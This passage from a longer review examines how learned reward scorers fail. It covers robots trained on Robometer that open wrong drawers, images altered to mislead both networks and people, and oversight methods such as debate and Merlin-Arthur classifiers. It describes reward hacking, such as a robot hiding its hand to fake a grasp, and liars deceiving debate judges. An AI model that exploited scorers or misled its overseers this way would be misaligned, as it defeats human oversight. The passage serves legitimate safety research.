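A short calculation shows why both outcomes grew. Suppose training seeks the highest average score but subtracts a penalty for departing from the robot's original behaviour, as developers often do with image generators. If an outcome has frequency q before training and p after it, the usual penalty is the average of ln(p/q), multiplied by a strength β. Training then maximises:

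Σ p × (score − β × ln(p/q))

Making one outcome slightly more frequent changes this total at a rate of score − β × ln(p/q) − β. At the best possible mix, the rate must be the same for every outcome, because otherwise a shift from an outcome with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. So score − β × ln(p/q) is the same for all outcomes, which gives:

p = q × exp(score/β) / Z

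Training multiplies each outcome's frequency by exp(score/β), and dividing by Z makes the frequencies add up to 100 percent.

Here is an invented example with β = 0.5, in which all attempts with the same outcome get the same score:

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
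| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

The products in the fifth column add up to Z = 2.23, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than the right one, because gentle training makes an outcome more common whenever its score is above the average of all attempts. That average is only about 0.35 here because many attempts fail and score low.

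Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 would give 65, 33 and 2 percent. With an even smaller β, the right drawer would eventually become the most common outcome in this example because it has the highest score. But real attempts with the same outcome get a range of scores, and the highest may belong to wrong-drawer failures. Strong training then replaces successes with those failures too. This happened in one run of a restricted version of the drawer training, where the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to guide its movements. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice that collapse, but the milder form of the problem looks like progress.

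After the training, Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the real scores of the robot's initial attempts and set β to match the rise in score during training. The formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula is only an approximation here because it only accounts for changes in how often the robot repeats movements it already makes, while training can also create new ones.

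### A prediction made before training

A stacking task was a harder test because the researchers fixed their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. At first it chose between the cubes mainly by position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the scores for these two outcomes and ignored the average across all attempts.

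Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would make the robot stack a near-red decoy more often when the decoy was in the second position. They predicted no increase when the two cubes swapped places, or when the robot trained with both near-red and blue decoys.

All three predictions were right. With the near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. In the other two arrangements, decoy stacks fell from 18 percent to zero, and success reached 88 and 84 percent. So training with the same scorer can work well or badly depending on where the cubes are.

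To use the rule, a developer must know which outcomes compete. With two kinds of decoy, applying the formula separately to each decoy colour would have given a wrong prediction for the near-red one. The researchers avoided this error because they had noticed that the robot chose by position. A developer who knows their robot less well might not notice such a pattern.

A developer can also use this comparison as a check before training. They run the untrained robot, label the outcomes, score the videos, and see whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine sets of training runs. It was right every time, and they had made seven of the predictions in advance. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by watching. However, someone must first think of the failure to look for. If the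 camera hides what happened, as in the grasping experiment, the person's labels will also be wrong.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also corrected the score without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's record of the scene and, in the copy, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. They then rendered new video frames for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back where it started and the middle one still shut. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

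Training on the repaired score raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. Training on the true signal gave about the same results. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. The real robot arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after ordinary Robometer training.

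Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not solve the problem, so the benefit came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave a score of zero whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre, made the robot much worse. In 85 of its 88 initial successes, the robot had also moved another drawer slightly, so the rule gave almost every good attempt a score of zero.

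The repair requires a simulator that can reset and redraw the scene, and a list of the objects that the instruction names. A developer who has only video of a real robot can't use it directly, although Luo and colleagues' controllers kept most of the benefit when they moved from the simulator to the real arm. If the simulator already records where everything is, the developer could also write a direct test of success, but she would have to define success separately for each task, which the repair avoids.

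It could also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the reset stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the attempt. The method would also fail for an instruction such as "clear the table", where the robot has to move objects that nobody named.

### Whether a movement looks natural

A simulator can show whether a robot opened the right drawer, but not whether the movement looked natural. Researchers have to ask people to judge that, usually through panels like those that rate speech and images.

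Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, collected 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots, performing 15 kinds of action. They used software to replace the figure in every clip with the same untextured body, so that a metal shell wouldn't reveal which ones were robots. Thirty people rated each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human-like). The researchers excluded five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest.

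Raters gave human jumps an average of 4.43 and jumps by real robots 1.20. The gap was smaller for walking, at 3.92 and 2.61. The human clips averaged well below 5, so a robot that scored 4 would be doing as well as many people. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, which used software designed for human bodies. Li and colleagues found that the software worked well on humanoids, but if it distorted robots' movements more than people's, the raters would have marked the robots down for errors the software introduced.

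Li and colleagues used the ratings to train PTR-Net, a scorer that predicts human-likeness from the sequence of body positions. It matched the ratings better than several general vision-language models did, even when those models had carefully written instructions. The researchers suggest using PTR-Net as a reward to make robots move more naturally. Its accuracy on existing clips would not show that this use is safe, because a robot in training, like an image generator, may produce new outputs that the scorer overrates.

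*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) gives a more favorable view of vision-language judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters graded clips of four-legged robots from three versions of a video generator. Gemini and the raters ranked the versions in the same order on naturalness and two other qualities, and the paper concludes that Gemini is a reliable proxy for human perception in this setting. But three versions can be ordered in only six ways, so a judge that guessed would match people on any one quality one time in six. The three qualities probably rise and fall together, so agreement on all three is weaker evidence than three independent matches would be. A judge could also rank the versions correctly on average and still misjudge many individual clips, and reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual clips.

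Measurements of physical plausibility may supply some of what human ratings lack. *PP-Motion* (2025) describes a scorer for generated human movement that learned from such measurements as well as from people's judgments. It was slightly more accurate than an earlier scorer at predicting which movements people had judged to be better. This is weak evidence, but the improvement would make sense if people notice some physically impossible movements even when they can't say what is wrong.

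A related task is to detect whether a movement came from a person or a machine. *I-Robot* presents a model that does this from body positions alone, using data from 38 kinds of humanoid. The question has a factual answer, so the model doesn't need human ratings. But its output doesn't measure how natural a movement looks, because a detector may rely on tiny regularities that no viewer would notice or mind.

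### Whether people can tell what a robot will do

People who work near robots also need to see where a movement is heading. Robotics researchers call a movement legible if an observer can quickly and confidently tell what the robot intends. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) distinguishes legible movement from predictable movement, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. A straight reach toward one of two cups may be the most predictable, but curving away from the other cup can show sooner which one the robot is reaching for.

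A robot can complete its task without being legible, so *Humanoid Factors* (2026) treats it as an open question whether training for success also produces movements that people can read. Researchers often measure legibility with a formula. The version in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) estimates, at each moment t of a movement that lasts T seconds, the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to earlier moments:

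legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(true goal at t) / Σ (T − t)

The formula calculates each possible goal's probability from path lengths. It adds the distance the robot has travelled so far to the shortest remaining distance to the goal, then subtracts the length of the direct route from start to goal. The result is the detour the robot would have made if that were its goal. If all goals were equally likely at the start, each goal's probability is proportional to exp(−detour).

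If a robot's hand has moved so that its detour would be 0.1 for the left cup and 1.1 for the right, the formula gives the left cup a 73 percent chance. Measuring the same distances in units a tenth as long would make the detours 1 and 11 and raise the left cup's chance to over 99.9 percent. The units therefore determine how quickly the imagined observer decides, and researchers can learn which setting is right only from real people's guesses.

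Legibility is easier than naturalness to test on people because the robot's goal is known. Researchers can stop a video early, ask viewers where the hand is going, and count the correct answers. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a method that can make a robot's movements more or less legible, but evaluates it only on simulated reaching and leaves tests with people to future work.

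A robot trained only on such a formula could raise its score with exaggerated curves that help nobody. The hallway study, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, limits this by adding a penalty for unsafe or inefficient paths. Its title indicates that the effects of legible motion also depend on whether the person is distracted. The path-length formula, however, assumes that the observer watches the whole movement.

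## Images altered to mislead both people and machines

The robot that held its hand in front of an object convinced the people watching that it had grasped the object, and the scorer trained on their choices probably learned the same mistake. The scorer would therefore have agreed well with those people. Developers usually test a scorer by comparing it with its raters, so they can find the errors that only the scorer makes but not the ones it shares with the raters.

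Errors that people and machines share are hard to find among ordinary images, because someone first has to know the right answer. Some researchers therefore start with a photograph, compute a small change that misleads a neural network, and test whether the change also misleads people. Nearly all have used networks that name objects rather than models that score quality.

### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

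Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten object-recognition networks confused cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 steps out of 255. Viewers could notice a change of this size on a screen, but with enough time they would usually still recognise the animal or vegetable. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the human eye does, so that the changes would not depend on details people can't see.

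Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and then pressed one of two keys to classify it, for example as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes after such a short glimpse even with unaltered photographs, which makes small effects easier to detect.

Almost any interference makes a picture harder to recognise, so extra errors alone would not show that people and networks share a weakness. The researchers therefore tested copies with the same change turned upside down, which was just as strong but no longer aligned with the picture. Accuracy was lower with the aligned change than with the upside-down one for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables.

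Trials without a correct answer gave better evidence. For example, a person might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". Damage to the picture alone would not favour either answer, but people chose the targeted one more than half the time in all three groups.

In these trials, the effect was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Everyone saw the images for equally long, and nobody told them how fast to answer, so this difference does not show that taking more time protects people. Some altered images may have been more convincing, so that people answered sooner and more often in the targeted direction. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the quick answers were the confident ones.

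### Unlimited time and two copies of one photograph

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers first repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit. People made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered images, compared with 8.9 percent when the change was upside down. The researchers acknowledge that the upright change may have covered the parts that distinguish a dog from a cat, in which case the extra errors would not mean that the change misled people in the same way as the networks.

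Their main experiments avoided this problem. People saw two copies of the same photograph, altered in different ways, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They couldn't rely on the original picture to choose because it was the same in both copies. The budgets ranged from 2 to 16 steps, and nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

In one experiment, people compared two copies of a photograph of a cat. The researchers had altered one to make networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other to make them less confident. People tended to choose the first, but perhaps only because it was sharper. In another experiment, the photograph showed something else. The researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and applied the mirror image of that change to the other, so the two changes were equally strong, though not necessarily equally visible.

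The third experiment is the most convincing. The researchers altered the two copies towards different things, such as a cat and a truck. In some blocks of trials they asked people to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. People's choices for the same pair changed with the question, which a general preference for sharp or distorted pictures can't explain. But the questions were strange, and someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the task in her own way.

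People chose the networks' favoured copy more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even a change of 2 steps out of 255 had a detectable effect, moving people's choices to 52 percent in the third experiment, whereas a network not used to make the images chose the targeted copy 85.3 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures correspond to score gaps of 0.08 and 1.76, so the effect on the network was about 22 times as large. Some people were probably not paying attention, which would pull their average towards 50 percent, but this can explain only a small part of the difference.

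A majority vote can strengthen a small shared bias like this one, as it would with the louder speech clips. If each rater has a 56 percent chance of choosing the altered copy, the majority of 101 raters will choose it 89 percent of the time. This applies only to pairs that are otherwise equal. A 56 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of:

ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

If one portrait is better by a gap of 1, people choose it 73 percent of the time. Adding 0.24 to the gap would raise this to 78 percent. So such a faint change could change which picture people choose in a close comparison, but would rarely make them prefer an obviously worse one.

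Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two types of network directly. People chose images altered using self-attention networks over those altered using convolutional ones about 61 percent of the time. Convolutional networks start by combining small neighbouring regions of an image, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts from the start. The self-attention network relied more on shape, and its changes tended to follow edges. Many current scorers, including HPSv3, use self-attention, so changes that raise their scores may influence people somewhat more than changes aimed at older networks.

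### Changes computed with adversarially trained networks

People respond much more strongly to altered images when the network used to alter them is itself hard to mislead. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed the images for a fifth of a second each to 119 online participants, who were asked to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

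The researchers measured the size of each change the same way as in the attacks on DreamSim, where the highest limit was 2. They focused on sizes up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising a picture. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of size 30 shifts a typical colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is much larger than the smallest changes in the experiments with paired copies.

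With changes of size 30, about 90 percent of answers did not name the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal didn't work either, so the effect depended on the content of the adversarially trained network's changes as well as their size.

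People were about as likely to give a wrong answer when they had 800 milliseconds as when they had 100. The method also worked on everyday pictures from the internet and social media, and people named the target 55 percent of the time.

This fits Croce and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training suppresses patterns people don't notice. To change the answer of a network trained this way, an alteration has to resemble the target more closely, and people notice that too. But the alteration had to be about twice as large for people to be as likely as a similar network to change their answers.

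Experiments on monkeys suggest that such changes can affect the visual system without being obvious. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network to compute nearly imperceptible image changes that would raise the activity of chosen groups of neurons in macaques. In three examples, the chosen groups became much more active, and in two of these their average activity was higher than any unaltered image had produced. Nearby groups changed little. The measured effects were generally smaller than the network predicted, and the recordings don't show what the monkeys thought they saw.

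If a generator exploits an ordinary scorer with patterns that don't affect people, a panel of raters will see no improvement, which exposes the problem. If the developer replaces that scorer with an adversarially trained one, the changes that still raise the score are more likely to influence the panel too. Some of these changes will be real improvements and others will be errors that the scorer and the panel share, and developers cannot tell which are which by comparing the scores with the panel's ratings.

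### Guessing a machine's answer

Psychologists have also disagreed about how far people and networks recognise the same things in very odd images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and asked them to guess which label a machine had given each one. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time.

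In a harder version, people chose from 48 labels, and 88 percent of one group agreed with the machine more often than chance. So did 90 percent of another group, whose members simply said what each picture was. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that these percentages are shares of participants, not of answers. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the machine once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it. They also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this rule, about 45 percent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10 percent of the pictures,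 compared with 2 percent for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two groups matched it on half or more.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested why people agreed with the network at all. One picture that the network called a volcano contained a bright orange curve. If the other labels offered are random, "volcano" may be the only one that fits. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing curve. Across ten such pictures, agreement fell from 49.8 percent with random labels to 28.5 percent with similar ones. Guessing would give 25 percent. The network chose its label from 1,000 possibilities with more than 99 percent confidence.

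The researchers also generated new patterns that looked like television static, and people did no better than chance on these. Agreement between networks did not predict agreement with people either. For 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were similar.

Ten percent is well above 2 percent, so some of the images contain features that people and networks connect with the same object. But Dujmović and colleagues better explain how significant this is, because people seem to use a colour or a curve to rule out labels that obviously don't fit.

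The experiments also give little evidence that people and machines make the same errors. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. Someone who has to pick a label and chooses "bagel" for a golden blob has not mistaken it for a bagel. But being forced to choose is also a problem when people rate generated images. If neither portrait looks much like an old fisherman, a rater may choose the one with a vaguely hat-like shadow, and the training data will record this weak resemblance as a preference.

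### Images made to divide the classifiers

Even if adversarially trained networks respond to the same changes as people, they often don't categorize things as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used controversial stimuli, which are images that make two models give confident but conflicting answers. This is similar to maximum differentiation for perceptual metrics.

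The researchers took four adversarially trained classifiers and searched an image generator's output for pictures on which two of them disagreed. One classifier might assign high confidence to "lion" and another to "race car" for the same picture. The researchers made 1,008 such images from eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

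Each classifier matched people's answers on its own images between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the others who saw the same image 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. People mostly agreed about what the images showed, even if the images looked odd.

The design guaranteed part of this result. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of those answers, so exactly one classifier matched each choice, and the average over all four had to be 50 percent. But the design did not guarantee that every classifier would be close to that average. If one had categorised images as people do, it could have matched people about 86 percent of the time while the others fell below 50. None matched people that often, even on images where all ten people agreed.

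Results are easier to interpret when they come from classifiers that weren't used to make the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained classifiers on the same images. On average, the classifiers' answers matched an individual person's 67.3 percent of the time, while two people's answers matched 81.3 percent of the time. The classifiers that best resisted small changes agreed with people no more often than the others did.

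These results are compatible with those of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. Adversarial training covers only small changes to photographs. People and adversarially trained networks may react to many of the same changes when images stay close to real photographs. The networks often make mistakes that people don't on images far from any photograph, and a comparison with people will reveal these mistakes if it includes such images. Image generators can also produce images like these during training, because they can redraw the whole picture.

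Networks can also keep giving the correct answer for images that people no longer recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to small photographs while keeping a network's original answer correct and its confidence near 100 percent. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5 percent of the most heavily altered images. A test with human viewers also suggested that the images were hard to recognise, but it had only five participants and is weak evidence. Adversarial training did not prevent the problem. If scorers behave similarly, a high and steady score would not guarantee that people can still recognise what a picture shows.

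Evidence suggests that people make some errors about sound that models don't. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on recordings that cause listeners to mishear what is there. On a measure where people score 1 by definition, the highest score for a model was 0.455. The model that most consistently reported the actual sound also did best on ordinary control recordings. Using the listeners' answers as the standard would have counted this model's correct reports as errors.

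### Pictures edited to win a choice

None of these experiments tested which image people prefer. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) came closer by editing ordinary pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates until AI models were more likely to choose them. The models had to decide, for example, which product to buy or which candidate to hire.

The researchers first told an image editor to keep the same object, place or person but make the picture more appealing. They then improved the instructions over many rounds, using a vision-language judge's choices and comments. The edits were easy to see. The editor added warm lighting, plants and more luxurious furniture to hotels, removed clutter from houses and showed them at twilight, and dressed job candidates in formal business clothes.

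These edits worked on the nine models tested and also on people. In three studies with 154 participants in total, people compared the original picture, a version edited once and a final version. Depending on the method used for the later rounds, they chose the originals in 29 to 30 percent of comparisons, the pictures edited once in 56 to 62 percent and the final ones in 62 to 68 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the first edit, which used a simple instruction.

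People and models agreed much less about finer differences. The researchers refined the pictures with three methods and compared the final results directly. The models chose one method's pictures only 13 to 31 percent of the time, whereas people chose them 51 percent of the time. People's choices did not differ significantly between the three methods. The studies were too small to detect slight preferences, but if people had rejected that method's pictures as often as the models did, the difference should have been visible. Much of what the later rounds gained with the models probably depended on preferences that people don't share.

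It is hard to say how much of the shared preference is an error. Cherep and colleagues concede that the line between presentation and substance can be unclear. Anyone might reasonably prefer a hotel with better furniture. But if the furniture exists only in the edited picture, a guest and an AI model booking for her will both choose the hotel for something it doesn't have.

Editing both pictures again to even out their lighting, background and other incidental features reduced the optimised versions' advantage with both people and models, but did not eliminate it for models. This suggests that presentation caused part of the effect, although the editing could also have removed something that matters to the choice.

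### Did the viewer make a mistake?

Someone could object that a person who sees a cat in an altered photograph of a dog may not be wrong. If an artist paints over the photograph until the dog looks like a cat, a viewer who says "cat" has understood the picture. A network can help do this with smaller changes than an artist would need, but that doesn't make the viewer wrong.

Elsayed and colleagues anticipated the objection. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from people's label for the unaltered photograph, and assumed that their changes were too small to alter what it showed. This was reasonable for their experiment, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. They warned that anyone who wants to mislead people who have no time limit will need a better standard for what counts as a mistake than how the picture looks to people.

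The objection is strongest against the experiment with nine animal categories. People gave much the same answers after 800 milliseconds as after 100, as we would expect if the picture now contained real features of the new animal. They also had no button for "a dog with crab-like markings", so some may have noticed both animals and chosen the more striking one. The 90 percent figure therefore shows that a well-chosen change can easily alter what people report, but it doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

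The objection is weaker against the experiments with paired copies, because a cat-directed change of 2 steps does not turn an omelette into a picture of a cat. But those participants had to say which copy was more cat-like, and perhaps one copy really was, very slightly. If so, they correctly detected a faint resemblance. An error would arise only if they, or a scorer trained on their answers, treated that resemblance as evidence for something else.

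When a person and a machine respond to an altered image in the same way, whether their response is an error depends on whether the person is judging taste, plausibility or an outside fact. If a viewer is judging taste and still prefers the altered portrait of the fisherman after a long look, the scorer's higher rating was correct. The change misled her only if she would take back her choice, perhaps after seeing that only the colours had become stronger.

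Judgments of plausibility can be checked. If a pattern draws attention away from a sixth finger, so that the rater and the scorer both approve the hand, a third person can show that both are wrong by counting the fingers. None of these experiments tested whether small changes can hide faults in this way. Judging whether a picture looks more like a dog or a cat is a different task from judging whether the dog has the right number of legs.

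The objection fails when the question is about a fact outside the image. If a photograph is supposed to show which animal was in a garden, and someone alters it so that the dog looks like a cat, then "cat" is the wrong answer, however reasonable it seems from the picture. The same is true of an altered medical scan or an altered video of a robot with a drawer, however many raters and scorers agree.

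Adding raters helps most when people's weaknesses differ. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images that lie near the borders between a network's categories and that people classify differently. The researchers adjusted models to individual participants, then used the models to choose images that would push two people towards different answers. A panel can average out these individual differences. But Veerabadran and colleagues found some images that influenced separate groups of people in the same direction, and adding raters would not remove that effect.

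### From naming objects to judging quality

Except for the studies of edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and people, these studies measured whether viewers changed what they called something or what they said it resembled. An overseer usually needs to know whether viewers would change their judgment of quality. An alteration can change either judgment without changing the other. For example, it can make a picture look more like a cat without making it look any better.

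Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more trustworthy. Judging trustworthiness is closer to judging quality than recognizing an object is, but neither group tested it. Judgments of trustworthiness may be easier to influence than judgments of whether an image shows a cat or a dog, because people have less definite evidence to go on. They may also be harder to influence, because object-recognition networks have learned nothing about trustworthiness directly.

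Researchers could test quality with the same design. They could alter one copy of the fisherman's portrait to raise its HPSv3 score, give the other copy the mirror image of that change, and ask people to choose the better portrait quickly. If people showed no preference, the higher score would come from a weakness of the scorer alone. If they preferred the first copy, the researchers could give a second group plenty of time and ask them to mark any faults before choosing. If the second group also preferred the first copy, that would suggest the change had improved the portrait. If the second group showed no preference, the researchers could give a third group the same amount of time without asking them to mark faults. If the third group preferred the first copy, then looking for faults had probably changed the second group's minds, and the scorer and the first group had made the same mistake.

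## Methods for helping people oversee what they cannot explain

Extra time and a brush for marking faults already help raters somewhat. AI safety researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, mostly for outputs that are too long or complicated for one person to check, such as programs and proofs. Judging a face is different because the judgment may have no steps to check.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

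Task decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that a person can answer, then combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a simpler model decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how debate can reduce a huge question to a tiny one. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million and must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

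A portrait 1,024 pixels square has 2²⁰ pixels, so halving it 20 times would leave a single pixel, which can't look wrong. A sixth finger would still be visible after several halvings because it fits in a small patch, but a lifeless expression might not be, since it can depend on how the eyes and mouth go together, and each may look fine alone.

Asking more questions also creates more chances for error. Suppose a rater checks ten parts of a good portrait and wrongly flags each part 5 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that she flags at least one part is:

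1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Her supervisor could require two flags before rejecting a portrait, but would then accept many portraits with one real fault.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI is used to do safety research, some of the smaller questions a problem is broken into will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Decomposition therefore helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They probably can for a picture of a guitarist, because "are the strings taut?" is easier to answer than "is this a real photograph?", but they may well be unable to for a face.

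Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of task without clear criteria. In the first, people judge easily even if they can't specify how, as when they tell whether an image contains a bus, so they can train a system directly on their judgments. In the second, people's judgments are systematically flawed, so they need help. Spotting synthetic faces belongs in the second group, since untrained people do little better than chance and sometimes worse.

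Critics of assisted oversight also worry that an overseer who relies on assistants' reports may lose or distort much of what people understand, because it is tacit and perceptual and comes from direct experience. If one assistant reports on the fisherman's eyes, another on his skin and a third on the light, all three reports could be accurate and the overseer might still not realise that the fisherman looks dead.

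Defenders reply that an AI system can be safe without sharing people's tacit understanding. That may be right about avoiding disasters, but a portrait scorer's only purpose is to predict how portraits look to people. A better reply is that assistants can show the overseer which parts of a picture to look at, and she can still judge it herself.

### Pointing at evidence

Irving and colleagues tested this idea with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to judge which digit a picture showed from only four or six randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs that could see the whole picture then played a game. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel to the judge. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

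| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its claim | Honest player wins, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is directly comparable with the random-pixel column because the judge chose among all ten digits in both. Debate improved accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six, even though one player was trying to mislead the judge.

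In the last column, both players named their digits at the start and the judge chose between those two, which made the judge's task easier. But the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted the picture as a loss if any of them fooled the judge. Committing to a digit hurts the liar because it can no longer switch to whatever digit fits the pixels already revealed.

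The lies that still worked mostly involved eights and nines. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was because the rules let an honest player reveal only bright pixels, so the player could not show a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. An assistant that can only mark faulty regions has a similar problem with a missing shadow or finger, unless the rater understands that a mark can mean something is missing there.

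The researchers also designed a version for people, with photographs of cats and dogs. The players could talk to the judge, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal games, the researchers found that lying was extremely difficult, but they reported no figures.

The digit game suggests a way to help an image rater. An assistant that suspects a hand is wrong could enlarge it, and the rater could count the fingers herself instead of trusting an argument. But the judge in the game already knew what digits look like. Pointing to a detail gives a rater information she lacked, so it won't help much if she has seen the whole face and still can't tell whether it is real.

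Training an assistant to point has a less obvious risk, which *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) analyses mathematically. A classifier called Arthur sees only the part of an image that a helper called Merlin selects. Suppose that sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever there is a boat and the sky whenever there is an island. If they train together, Arthur can learn this code and classify every picture correctly, even though neither sea nor sky is evidence of a boat or an island.

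A second selector, Morgana, fixes this by trying to fool Arthur. For example, she shows him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he answers "island". Because Arthur doesn't know who chose the part he sees, he learns to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to find something that distinguishes boats. Similarly, when a developer trains an assistant and a scorer together, the scorer's accuracy alone doesn't show that the marked regions contain the faults.

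Even with Morgana, a good record can rest on poor evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six different fruits. The second has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one with all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, the game goes wrong only on the two pictures with six items. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it is no evidence for either class. Their guarantee therefore depends on how unevenly such features cluster in the two classes, which is hard to calculate for real photographs.

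Pointing to pixels also works badly on realistic pictures. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) tried the Merlin game on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Arthur was right only 15 percent of the time on CIFAR-100 and 35 percent on ImageNet. When Merlin instead selected 32 concepts from a fixed list of words, such as words from image captions, accuracy rose to 83 and 67 percent.

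Some of this improvement must come from better networks. The concepts came from CLIP, which was already trained on a huge number of captioned images, while the pixel version of Arthur started from a small recognition network. The concept version also puts the evidence back into words. That works for recognising a coffee mug, but the list may have no word for what looks slightly wrong about a face.

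### Arguing about a picture the judge cannot see

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, went further and gave the judge only text. Four small vision-language models answered questions about images, and some of the questions required mathematics or college-level knowledge. When two models disagreed, each described the image and argued for its answer over two rounds, and the judge, a text-only model, decided. For comparison, the judge also questioned one model at a time, an arrangement called consultancy.

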